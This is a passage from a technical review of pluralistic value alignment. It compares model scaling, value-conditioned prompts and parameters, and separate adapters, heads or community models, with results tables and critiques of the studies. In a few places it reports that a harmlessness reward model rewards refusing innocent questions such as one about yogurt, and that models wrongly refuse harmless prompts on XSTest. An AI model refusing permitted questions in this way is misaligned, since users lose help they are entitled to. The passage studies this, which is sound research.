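| 9B | 2.16 | 1.68 | 1.92 | 70.50 |
| 35B mixture of experts | 0.76 | 1.50 | 1.13 | 66.89 |

Cui and colleagues also looked for gradient conflict among ten task categories. They scored each pair by how negative the cosine between their gradients was, counting positive cosines as zero. The average score was 0.020 and the highest was 0.112. Because they found so little conflict, they attribute the generalists' losses mainly to limited capacity.

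That conclusion rests on ruling out only one alternative, and the test doesn't fully rule it out. The test compared gradients with respect to the model's output, averaged over each category, so the cosines show whether the categories push the output in opposite directions. Two categories could still pull the same internal weights in opposite directions. A second measurement, on the router weights in the mixture of experts, showed even less conflict, but the router is a tiny part of the model.

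The shrinking gap fits the capacity explanation, although most of the improvement is in classification. The largest model's specialists scored no higher than the 2B model's, and its generalist scored below the 9B generalist. Its gap may therefore be small partly because its specialists were weak. The comparison between the 2B and 9B models is less affected by this problem, and the average gap fell by about a third between them.

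### When small models run out of room

Nair and Tao (2026), in *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, report what they call negative transfer in models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. They use the term for a model that does worse after fine-tuning than before, even when it learns only one task. These are accuracies on OrcaMath, a set of school mathematics problems, after training on 10,000 examples from the same set:

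| Model | Before | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 6.0% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 11.5% | 9.2% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.0% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| OLMo-1B | 7.0% | 10.4% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 18.5% | 24.2% | 22.1% |

Nair and Tao argue that the smallest models are so full of earlier knowledge that new training damages it. But the 360-million-parameter model improved when LoRA trained only a small adapter, which is evidence against a simple shortage of capacity. Full fine-tuning probably failed because of how it changed the weights. Nair and Tao used the same learning rate for full fine-tuning at every size, and a lower one might have worked for the smallest models.

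*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) offers a better test because it varied how full a model was while keeping its size fixed. The researchers trained 6-million-parameter models mainly on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty for changing their earlier predictions. A model that had seen 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model that had seen 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

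A model's spare capacity therefore depends on its earlier training as well as its size, and a small model trained on a very large amount of text may have little left. Among models with the same loss before fine-tuning, larger ones forgot less. Replaying earlier training data during fine-tuning reduced forgetting more than increasing model size did, and text the model generated itself worked about as well as the original data.

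In another of their experiments, a 205-million-parameter model trained with LoRA learned less new mathematics and forgot more of the original text than one trained with full fine-tuning. Freezing the base model's weights therefore doesn't guarantee that its earlier behaviour survives while the adapter is active.

An adapter also has its own capacity, set by its rank. *From Isolation to Alignment* (2025) compares multi-adapter designs with a single LoRA adapter whose rank is high enough to give it a similar number of trainable weights. The single adapter was competitive on a selection of ordinary language tasks. A group of adapters can therefore beat one small adapter just by having more weights, so a fair test of separate adapters for separate values should compare them with a single adapter that has about as many trainable weights as the whole group.

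### Model size and value data

Two studies trained models of different sizes on helpfulness and harmlessness data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained reward models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on an early version of the HH-RLHF dataset. Raising the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4 percent in the smallest model and 1.5 percent in the largest. Larger models were also less sensitive to the proportions of the two kinds of data.

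If a model could satisfy both objectives perfectly, changing their relative weight in training wouldn't matter, so the largest model had come closer to satisfying both. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. On this account, size helps a model recognise which value a prompt calls for, which is different from giving it more room to store both.

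In the second study, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained six smaller reward models on each half of HH-RLHF and on both together. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs of the kinds each model trained on. The gap is the mean of the two single-objective scores minus the combined model's score:

| Model | Helpful only | Harmless only | Both | Gap |
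|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% | 5.9 |

The gap nearly disappears in the largest SmolLM2 model but shows no steady trend across the GPT-2 models. GPT-2 large may have trained badly. It did worse than GPT-2 medium on helpfulness alone, its combined runs varied far more than those of any other model, and all six models used the same learning rate.

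Results on XSTest, a set of prompts that sound dangerous, support Bai and colleagues' explanation. Some of the prompts are dangerous, while others only contain alarming words. As size increased, the combined SmolLM2 models correctly preferred to refuse 70, 90 and 98 percent of the dangerous prompts, and correctly preferred to answer 66, 67 and 68 percent of the harmless ones. The larger models therefore recognised more of the dangerous prompts without wrongly refusing more of the harmless ones.

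Storage capacity is unlikely to be the bottleneck. Marek and colleagues estimate that a language model can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which gives even SmolLM2-135M at least 270 million bits. A preference label carries at most one bit, so the 161,000 comparisons in the training data contain at most 161,000 bits about people's choices, less than 0.1 percent of the model's capacity. However, a model already at capacity would still have to overwrite something to store them, and training may not find such a compact form.

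Tanwar and Atanasova locate the competition in particular neurons. They selected the 10 percent of neurons most active on helpfulness data in the helpful model, and the 10 percent most active on harmlessness data in the harmless model. Neurons in both groups made up about 50 percent of the combined set, compared with 30 percent for a random selection. Switching off these shared neurons in the combined model lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests, while switching off the neurons specific to one objective lowered it by about a point or less.

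They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each single-objective model into the combined one. On harmlessness tests, the two sources usually pushed the combined model's accuracy in opposite directions. The effect on helpfulness tests was close to zero. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude from the harmlessness results that the objectives compete for the same neurons. But a neuron that detects refusals would produce the same result if the helpful model penalised refusals and the harmless model rewarded them. Both objectives require detecting refusals, so sharing that neuron needn't mean that the network is short of neurons.

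### A minority's norms as a rare task

When few training examples express a minority's norms, learning those norms resembles learning a rare task. By analogy with the OLMo results, a small model might fail to learn them even if nothing in the majority's data contradicts them. This is an inference, because neither Huang and colleagues nor Cui and colleagues used value data. The two studies that used value data compared helpfulness with harmlessness, not a majority's values with a minority's.

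The analogy is imperfect in two ways. First, groups share many norms, so a model can learn much of what a minority believes from everyone else's examples. Only the distinctive norms are rare, and their utility may be very low because they affect few questions. Second, the simple network gives no useful answer on a task it fails to learn, whereas a language model is likely to apply the majority's norm. On requests for dangerous help, the combined SmolLM2-135M preferred the refusal only 15 percent of the time, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing, apparently because its training on helpfulness determined the answer where its training on harmlessness was too weak.

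Extra capacity can't reduce the lowest achievable loss when people give opposite answers to the same input and nothing in the input identifies who is answering. It could help with a minority norm that applies to different questions, or one that comes with a label the model lacks the capacity to use. To distinguish these cases, developers could repeat the experiment in *MaxMin-RLHF* with reward models of several sizes. In that experiment, accuracy on the minority's preferences fell as the minority's share of the data shrank. If larger models recovered much of the lost accuracy, a shortage of capacity would be a likely cause. On pairs where the two groups gave opposite labels, accuracy for the minority should stay low at every size.

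## One shared model told whose values to apply

Increasing a model's size doesn't provide information about whose answer a user wants. Conditioning supplies that information, and it is the baseline for any modular method because choosing the right module requires the same information.

A model with only two adjustable numbers shows how conditioning resolves the contradiction in the sibling story. Let the log-odds of answering "tell" be

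$$s = a + bc$$

Here $c$ is +1 if the prompt puts honesty first, −1 if it puts autonomy first, and 0 if it states neither. The model's default leaning is $a$, and its responsiveness to the stated value is $b$. If both start at zero, the gradient with respect to $(a, b)$ is $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ for the honesty example and $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ for the autonomy example. The gradients have opposite $a$ components and equal $b$ components, so their cosine is 0, compared with −1 when the prompts lack the label. With equal numbers of each example, training raises $b$, leaves $a$ unchanged, and can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

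Training separates the two contexts less well at first if the model represents the context only weakly. Suppose $c$ is ±0.1 instead of ±1, and 70 percent of the examples put honesty first. A training step of size 1 raises $a$ by 0.2 and $b$ by 0.05. The log-odds of "tell" become 0.205 when honesty comes first and 0.195 when autonomy does, so the model favors the majority's answer in both contexts. Longer training would fix this, because a large enough $b$ fits every example.

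### Preferences that reverse with the context

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the work of a reward model into two steps: identify the context, then compare the answers in that context. Let $\Delta_c$ be how much better one answer is than another in the true context $c$. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the model's estimate of that gap, and $\hat c$ the context it assumes. They show that

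$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

Suppose telling is better by 2 units for a user who puts honesty first. The model estimates 1.5 if it knows the user's priority and −1.5 if it assumes the user puts autonomy first. Under the wrong assumption, its error is 3.5, of which 0.5 comes from imperfect judgement and 3 from the wrong context. A model that judges well in a known context therefore mostly needs someone to state the context, or a good way to infer it.

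To test whether models use context, Pitis and colleagues built datasets of more than 20,000 examples in which the preferred response reverses with the context. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The better essay in one context gives verified nutritional and historical facts, and in the other it considers the food industry's economics. A model that ignores the context picks the same essay both times, so it is right half the time.

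Existing models did better with the context than without it but did not always use it. After fine-tuning on the reversed pairs, a reward model with 7 billion parameters outperformed GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, so training can teach a model to use context. The test is fairly easy because GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples to be clear once the context is known. Preferences about things like pizza essays also differ from moral commitments.

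Chat systems usually receive such context in a system prompt, a message the model reads before the user's question. Developers can also train on varied system prompts. Pitis and colleagues used a dataset built for this, which pairs each user question with several system prompts. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) instead infers a simple reward from example answers written for different audiences, then trains the model to answer the same prompt differently for each audience. This training improved the base model, and it also improved the model after ordinary fine-tuning on the examples.

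### Writing rewards or weights into the prompt

A user may want a balance between values rather than one value on its own. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, handle this with supervised fine-tuning:

1. Score each training answer with a reward model for every objective.
2. Write those scores into the prompt, and train the model to produce the answer that earned them.
3. When the model is in use, write the desired scores into the prompt instead.

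The method used about 10 percent as many GPU hours as a reinforcement-learning baseline. Its weak point is the choice of scores to request. When *MetaAligner* (2024) used this kind of model as a baseline on HH-RLHF, it requested the highest value of each reward in the training data (4.19, 3.03 and 1.58). If the objectives conflict, perhaps no training answer earned all three, in which case the model has to extrapolate.

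Later methods state in the prompt how much the user wants each value to count, and train the model by reinforcement learning. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), Lee, Cho and Park start their prompts with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a system message that describes each objective. The model answers, reward models score the answer on each objective, and training raises the weighted total of the scores. Users can change the balance between objectives by editing the line.

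The developer must decide which weightings of the values to train on. They can draw these from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters $\alpha$ control whether most draws fall near an even balance or near the extremes. Lee and colleagues tried three settings, and none was best for every pair of values. Concentrating on even balances was best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness.

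An average over the draws can also hide a badly served group. If training improves the score by 1 on 90 percent of weightings and lowers it by 1 on the other 10 percent, the average rises by 0.8. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore lets an adversary choose the distribution:

$$\max_\theta \min_\alpha \; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\big[J_w(\pi_\theta)\big]$$

Here $J_w$ is the average weighted reward when the prompt requests weights $w$. In each round, the model answers eight prompts with different weights. The algorithm then shifts $\alpha$ towards the weights with the lowest returns and trains the model on 64 prompts drawn from the new distribution.

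Lee and colleagues compared MAESTRO with other ways of balancing harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, using Llama-2-7B each time. Hypervolume is the area of score pairs that a method's settings match or beat, measured from a poor reference point:

| Method | Models trained | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Return at the worst-served weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy per weighting | 11 | 101.9 | – | – |
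| Rewarded Soups (merged experts) | 2 | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups (merged experts) | 2 | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1 | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| Panacea (weights set inside the adapter) | 1 | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | 1 | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

The comparison with separate policies, one trained for each weighting, matters most here because those policies share no newly trained weights. Lee and colleagues plot the scores but don't tabulate them. In the plot, MAESTRO's front matches or exceeds that of the separate policies. Each separate policy took about 9.3 GPU hours to train, roughly as much as MAESTRO took for all the weightings. With perfect training, a shared model could at best equal the separate policies, so where MAESTRO does better, they must have fallen short of their own optimum.

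Rewards-in-Context did worst on both measures, and its front fell even further behind when Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with reward models that no method had trained on. They suggest that Rewards-in-Context had learned the quirks of the reward models it trained on. MAESTRO stayed ahead under the new reward models. It also stayed ahead of Bone Soups at all three learning rates they tried, so its lead is unlikely to be due to a lucky setting.

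### How strongly do helpfulness and harmlessness conflict?

MAESTRO's result would mean little if the objectives hardly conflicted. Lee and colleagues checked by asking how often two reward models put the same two answers in the same order. They used answers from the model before reinforcement learning, which favoured neither objective:

| Objectives | Dataset | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 26.0% |
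| Harmlessness and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 26.1% |
| Humour and helpfulness | BeaverTails | 35.6% |
| Humour and helpfulness | HH-RLHF | 38.3% |
| Summary quality and faithfulness | Reddit posts | 43.6% |

Unrelated scores would agree half the time, so agreement of only 26 percent shows strong opposition, stronger than the 54 percent of opposed labels in BeaverTails would suggest. A single conditioned model could still move between helpfulness and harmlessness. When asked which animals to hunt for fun, it listed deer, ducks and geese if the prompt requested full helpfulness, and refused if the prompt requested full harmlessness.

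Some of the opposition comes from the reward models rather than the values. The harmlessness model for HH-RLHF rewards refusing even innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while a different harmlessness model penalises the same refusals. The paper also doesn't restrict its comparison to answers to the same prompt, so the 26 percent figure may include pairs of answers to different prompts. Such pairs would show that safe answers tend to be less helpful, but not that the two values conflict on a single question.

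### Feeding the weights into the parameters

A developer can also use the weights to change the model's parameters directly. In *Conditional Language Policy* (2024), Wang, Kidambi and colleagues keep several copies of selected parameters and combine them according to the requested weights. With two objectives,

$$\theta(w) = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2$$

Each round of training samples a set of weights, uses them to combine the copies, and generates answers with the combined model. It then updates the copies to increase the answers' reward under the same weights. Unlike models merged after training, the copies learn while combined. Wang and colleagues found that this method gave better trade-offs than existing approaches on two summarisation datasets.

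Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, compared this with writing the setting into the prompt. Their setting was a level of caution $\alpha$, which tells the model to maximise the average reward of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of its answers. In most tests they used Pythia-70M, a very small model. These are its safety scores at two levels that the conditioned model never saw in training:

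| Method | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Starting model with the level in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| One model conditioned through its parameters | 8.54 | 9.19 |
| A separate model trained for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 |

The conditioned model performed nearly as well as the separate models, with only about 1 percent more parameters than one of them. Liu and colleagues also trained a model with the caution level in its prompt, and it did worse than parameter conditioning, but a 70-million-parameter model may just be bad at reading numbers in a prompt. Caution levels are also more alike than opposed values are.

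Karouzos and Aletras (2026) tested larger models on helpfulness and harmlessness in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*. Their method, LambdaMix, adds one LoRA adapter per objective and scales each by its requested weight. The mixed model writes several answers to each prompt. The algorithm standardises each objective's scores within that group, adds them using the same weights, and makes answers with higher totals more likely. Each adapter can learn from both objectives, so LambdaMix is between a shared model and separate modules.

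On Qwen3.5-9B, Karouzos and Aletras compared LambdaMix with a prompt-conditioned model and with versions that kept the weights at 50/50 in parts of training. The ranges show how far each average score moved as the requested weights changed from one extreme to the other:

| Method | Adapter parameters | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in the prompt | 6.6M | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.776 |
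| LambdaMix | 13.2M | 1.93 | 1.98 | 0.874 |
| Only the adapter mixture varies | 13.2M | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.814 |
| Only the reward weights vary | 13.2M | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.796 |
| Neither varies | 13.2M | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.820 |

Having two adapters isn't enough to make a model adjustable. The scores covered a wide range only when training varied the adapter mixture and the reward weights together, though Karouzos and Aletras leave open whether the two have to match. The comparison in the table is also unequal, because LambdaMix has twice as many adapter parameters as the prompt-conditioned model. The version that never varied the weights achieves about 45 percent of the gain in hypervolume. LambdaMix's much wider range is therefore better evidence for it than its hypervolume is.

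With the objectives weighted equally, LambdaMix scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness than all ten separately trained specialists, including those trained for one objective alone. Each specialist had a single adapter of 6.6 million parameters, so size might again explain some of the gap. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that values must interfere whenever they share newly trained weights. The exception to LambdaMix's lead was Olmo 3 7B, where a mixture of experts achieved a higher hypervolume.

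The prompt-conditioned model's narrow range seems to contradict MAESTRO's success with prompts, but the two studies used different models, training algorithms and practice weights, and neither tested the other's method. On Qwen3-4B, *One Model for All* (2026), which also puts the weights in the prompt, had the widest range of the earlier conditioned methods. Its ranges were 0.58 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 and 0.32 for LambdaMix. The advantage of parameter conditioning therefore varies a lot between models.

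Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce an older method, MO-ODPO, which puts reward weights in the prompt but learns only which of two sampled answers has the higher weighted reward. If the starting model's answers are so similar that the same one wins at every weighting, training won't teach the model to use the weights. In their runs, the model struck nearly the same balance between rewards whatever the prompt requested. The method's developers had obtained a wide range of balances with a larger model and longer training.

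### When a model stops following the stated value

Models can also lose the ability to follow a stated value. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on everyday dilemmas from CDEval, a dataset built around six cultural dimensions such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained each model on only one side of one dimension, then stated a principle in the prompt and told the model to answer by it.

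At the start, the models could follow either side. As training went on, they followed the opposite side less and less, and eventually gave the trained side's answer whichever side the prompt requested. This happened even on topics that weren't in the training data. It also happened with DPO and reinforcement learning, and the loss was greater when the penalty for diverging from the starting model was weaker. The loss came later in free-form answers, so some models that no longer chose the opposite side's option could still argue for it.

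The models usually failed to identify the answer that matched the requested principle, rather than identifying it but not giving it. Dierking and colleagues then trained the final Llama models to identify which side each answer expresses. After a few updates, the rates at which the models identified and gave the requested answer both rose from near zero to more than 90 percent, while the models largely kept their trained defaults. The training questions resembled the steering prompts, so some of this recovery may be transfer between similar tasks.

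The quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning hadn't used up the capacity needed for the other side. In the two-number model, one-sided training could raise the default $a$ to 5 while responsiveness $b$ stays at 2, so the answer is "tell" in both contexts. Raising $b$ to 6 changes the answer to "keep the secret" when autonomy comes first, without changing the answer when the prompt states no value. So developers may be able to restore steerability without adding a module for the neglected value.

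They still have to choose what the model does when nobody states a context. Dierking and colleagues suggest setting a target share $q$ for each perspective and penalising departures from it. If ordinary training would give the perspectives shares $p$, the best compromise is proportional to

$$p^{\,1-t}\,q^{\,t}$$

where $t$ runs from 0 to 1 as the penalty grows stronger. Suppose ordinary training would make a model say "tell" 98 percent of the time, and the target is 60 percent. With $t = 0.5$, the model says it about 90 percent of the time. In two preliminary tests, the method moved the model's answers closer to the target. It controls the default, and whether it also preserves obedience to stated values is an open question.

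### Uneven obedience

Even without one-sided fine-tuning, prompts shift some values more easily than others. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) prompted models to express values at four levels, from strong rejection to strong endorsement. Answers about benevolence and universalism stayed close to the default even when the models were told to strongly reject those values. Answers about security moved mostly downwards, because the models already endorsed it too strongly to go much higher.

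Reward models are biased too. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) gave them profiles that combined a user's values, drawn from the World Values Survey, with the user's style preferences. The models still favoured secular values and self-expression, and when a profile didn't rank values against style, they tended to favour responses that matched the user's style over ones that matched the user's values. Training a language model with such a reward model could teach it to give religious users secular answers in the tone they prefer.

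How strongly models follow the values in a prompt also varies by language. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) used prompts that favoured either individual rights or government authority, and measured the difference in how far models endorsed limits on rights. A difference near 0 means the prompt had no effect, and one near 4 is very large. The difference averaged 3.10 in English, higher than in Romanian or Chinese, but Claude Sonnet 4 was least steerable in English. A model's default endorsement poorly predicted how far prompts would move it. Gemma 3 27B had the second-lowest default endorsement but moved the most.

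Prompt wording might account for some of the variation between languages. Zhang, Zhou and Ergen (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, searched automatically for system prompts that work well in five languages, and raised scores on their accuracy and consistency measures by 5 to 10 percent. They tested ordinary tasks, so the gain may not carry over to values.

A model can follow a persona faithfully and still misrepresent a user who disagrees with most of their group. Pitis and colleagues found that specific criteria predicted preferences better than described scenarios did, and that scenarios did better than a single user profile. But they could infer a useful profile from only 16 to 32 of a person's choices, and a profile inferred this way may avoid some of the stereotyping that comes with a group label.

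Contexts absent from training are the hardest to judge. Liu and colleagues' model handled untrained caution levels well, but each lay between two levels it had been trained on. In a harder test, MAESTRO was trained on harmlessness and helpfulness, then given a new prompt to balance humour against helpfulness. It could do so, and its scores covered four to five times the range of the starting model's. Humour and helpfulness have short, familiar descriptions, though, and a small community's norms may be much harder to convey in a sentence.

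## A separate adapter, head or model for each value

A community whose norms can't be stated in a sentence can still supply examples of the answers it wants. A developer can then train a separate set of weights on those examples. Training on other communities' data won't change those weights.

### What isolation guarantees and what it costs

Take a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ and one LoRA adapter $B_vA_v$ for each value $v$. During training on an example for value $v$, only that value's adapter is active, so the layer computes

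$$h = (W_0 + B_vA_v)\,x$$

Each adapter's loss doesn't depend on the other adapters, so its gradient with respect to them is exactly zero. Training the autonomy adapter therefore can't change what the honesty adapter has learned, whatever the labels or training order.

In the two-number model of the sibling story, separate modules help when the shared model represents the stated value weakly. With $c = \pm 0.1$, one honesty example at step size 1 raises the log-odds of "tell" to 0.505 when honesty comes first and to 0.495 when autonomy does. With a separate number for each value, the same example raises the log-odds to 0.5 when honesty comes first and leaves them at 0 when autonomy does. If the shared model represents the value strongly ($c = \pm 1$), the log-odds are 1 and 0, so the honesty example has no effect when autonomy comes first, even without a second module.

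Spillover is useful on questions where the values agree, because an example that teaches one value also teaches the other. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, for instance, honesty training also helped with instruction-following. Isolated adapters lose this benefit.

The system also needs a way to choose the adapter, such as a user setting or a learned router like the one in *CuMA* (2026). Choosing the right group's adapter doesn't guarantee a good answer. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can respond to a group label without representing that group faithfully.

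Storage is a smaller problem at first. Karouzos and Aletras used adapters with 6.6 million weights, which take about 13 megabytes each at two bytes per weight, so a thousand of them would take less space than the 9-billion-parameter base model. But if every ranking of values needs its own adapter, five values require 120 adapters and ten require about 3.6 million. Collecting training data for every ranking would become impossible long before storage ran out.

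### Separate heads on a shared network

The last layer of a language model, its output head, turns the network's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token. Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, give each objective its own head. Their method, MAH-DPO, works as follows:

1. Copy the original head once per objective, adding a little random noise to each copy.
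2. Send each preference pair to the head for its objective, and compute the DPO loss there.
3. Update each head with its own loss, and update the shared network with a weighted sum of all the losses.
4. When the model is in use, pick one head or average the heads' scores.

Separate heads isolate only the last layer, so opposed gradients still update the same weights in the rest of the network. The heads are also linear, so averaging their scores is the same as averaging their weights. A fixed mixture of heads is therefore an ordinary model with one merged head. On Qwen2.5-7B, running two heads instead of one added about 1 gigabyte of memory and 13 percent to the response time.

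Shen and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 preference pairs from UltraFeedback where helpfulness and honesty disagree. They illustrate the conflict with a question about what Real Madrid's president thinks of Ronaldo's contract. The helpfulness head speculates about Ronaldo's future, while the honesty head keeps to what the source passage supports. These are average scores from reward models:

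| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| One head, pooled pairs | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| MODPO | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| Merged single-objective models | 0.607 | 0.350 |
| MAH-DPO, helpfulness head | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| MAH-DPO, honesty head | 0.605 | 0.360 |
| MAH-DPO, average of the two heads | 0.612 | 0.353 |

Shen and colleagues attribute the single head's collapse to forcing contradictory signals into shared parameters. But contradiction alone doesn't predict a collapse. With equal numbers of opposed pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when the model keeps its original odds between the two answers, and that model should score about as well as it did before training. DPO constrains only the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so training may have made both answers less likely and pushed the model towards worse text.

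MODPO and the merged models avoided the collapse without separate heads. The helpfulness head beat MODPO by 0.008 on helpfulness and 0.012 on honesty, and the merged models by 0.013 and 0.001. Standard deviations across three runs ranged from 0.001 to 0.010, so the advantage is small. The two heads also differ by only 0.015 on helpfulness and 0.010 on honesty, which suggests that most of the learning happened in the shared network. The baselines don't include a shared model with the desired value in its prompt, so the test can't show that separate heads work better than a label in the prompt.

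Averaging the heads worked better than using them separately when the values mostly agreed. On the full dataset, where helpfulness and honesty disagree on only 24 percent of samples, the average beat every individual head on that head's own objective.

### One adapter for each value or culture

Many projects train one adapter per group for convenience. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset of values from different countries, includes country-specific DPO adapters but presents them as a simple testbed, not as the best route to pluralism. Such adapters provide evidence about interference only when someone also trains a joint adapter on the same data for comparison.

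Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoA*, made that comparison for cultural preferences. Language models tend to favour Western names, foods and drinks, even in a sentence about a Korean dessert drink. The researchers measured how often a model scored a Western item above a local one. The target is 0 percent when the sentence names the local culture and 50 percent when it gives no cultural cue. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with one adapter for each of ten languages, then with a single adapter for all ten:

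| Model | With a cultural cue (target 0) | Without a cue (target 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 36.4 | 43.4 |
| Unmodified, with the culture stated in the prompt | 36.2 | 40.5 |
| Ten adapters, loss weights adjusted by language | 15.2 | 50.3 |
| Ten adapters, default loss weights | – | 53.5 |
| One joint adapter, default loss weights | 17.2 | 56.2 |

The comparison is fairly even because the joint adapter can infer the relevant culture from the language of the sentence. With a cue, the joint adapter achieved 91 percent of the separate adapters' improvement. Without one, it was 5.9 points further from the target, but the gap shrinks to 2.7 points when the separate adapters also use the default loss weights. Lee and colleagues suggest that interference between languages may explain the remaining gap, which is not much larger than the standard errors of 1.4 and 1.7. Limited capacity is another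 possible cause, since the joint adapter seems to have had only a tenth as many trainable weights as the ten separate adapters together.

Each of the ten adapters also had to learn to prefer the local item in a pair after a cue, and to treat the same two items equally without it. Lee and colleagues trained these objectives with a version of PCGrad, a gradient surgery method, then got essentially the same results with a plain weighted sum. When the input showed which objective applied, the adapter could learn both without gradient surgery.

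In another comparison, a shared adapter did better than separate ones. *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026) compares separate adapters for Chinese, Indonesian and Sinhala questions about values with one adapter trained on all three. The shared adapter averaged 79.6 percent accuracy and the separate ones 77.0 percent. Sharing raised accuracy from 83.4 to 89.0 percent in Sinhala and from 68.7 to 71.5 percent in Indonesian, but barely changed it in Chinese.

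Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, found a benefit from training separate adapters for instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They assigned each UltraFeedback pair to the value on which its two answers' ratings differed most, trained the four adapters, then combined them into one and trained it a little further. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.0 across five benchmarks with this combined adapter, compared with 46.0 when a single adapter replaced the four.

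About 1.2 of those 3 points come from one benchmark's helpfulness questions, where accuracy fell from 67.8 to 55.9 percent. That set has only 59 questions, so the drop is seven answers. Separating the pairs didn't help by itself either, since assigning them to the four adapters at random lowered the average to 45.3.

Kim and Lee don't attribute the benefit to avoiding gradient conflict, because the four values' gradients had an average cosine of +0.51. They averaged each gradient over 128 pairs before taking the cosine, which reduces noise. Bhandari and colleagues had found cosines near zero between honesty and instruction-following on the same dataset. The models and settings differ, but Kim and Lee's higher cosine is consistent with the suspicion that noise hid agreement between the gradients in the earlier measurements.

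### Community models that advise a larger model

*Modular Pluralism* separates communities more completely by giving each one its own language model. The researchers fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B, each on either news or social media posts from the left, centre or right. A larger model receives these models' comments as text, so it can be a commercial model whose weights are not public.

Depending on the kind of pluralism wanted, the larger model summarises the comments, picks one, or averages the answers they lead to. In the 2024 experiments, the summaries covered 68.5 percent more of the relevant values on average than the baselines did. ChatGPT's accuracy at judging whether a stated value supports or opposes an action rose from 60.0 to 73.0 percent. The distance between its answers and national survey results fell from 0.435 to 0.316, where 0 is a perfect match.

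The system could also expand without retraining. Adding a model trained on Asian cultural texts reduced the distance for Japan and India by 5.2 percent on average, and adding one trained on African texts reduced it for Nigeria and Kenya by 6.7 percent. Results for unrelated communities stayed about as good as before.

Separate weights didn't prevent every kind of interference, however. Only about half of the community models' comments were reflected in the larger model's final answer. When the researchers added models for cultures around the world, the system became worse at matching American survey answers, although no existing weights had changed. With more comments to choose from, the larger model may have picked the wrong one more often.

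The 2024 baselines included the larger model alone, but did not include one model fine-tuned on all six communities' texts. Later systems have mostly done better without separate community models. In *VISPA*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) retested the system on *VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions on which people's values differ. For six of seven larger models, adding the community models lowered the share of relevant values in the answers. With Gemma-7B, the share fell from 38.6 to 22.2 percent.

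In *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), prompting one model to answer in several roles beat Modular Pluralism with all seven models tested. But Modular Pluralism's community models were trained on political news and social media, so they may have had little to add about health.

Zheng and colleagues also generate a separate comment for each value, but they use a single model and shift its internal activity in a direction associated with each value. On Modular Pluralism's datasets, with Llama-2-13B, this method covered 30.3 percent of the relevant values, compared with 22.2 percent for the community models.

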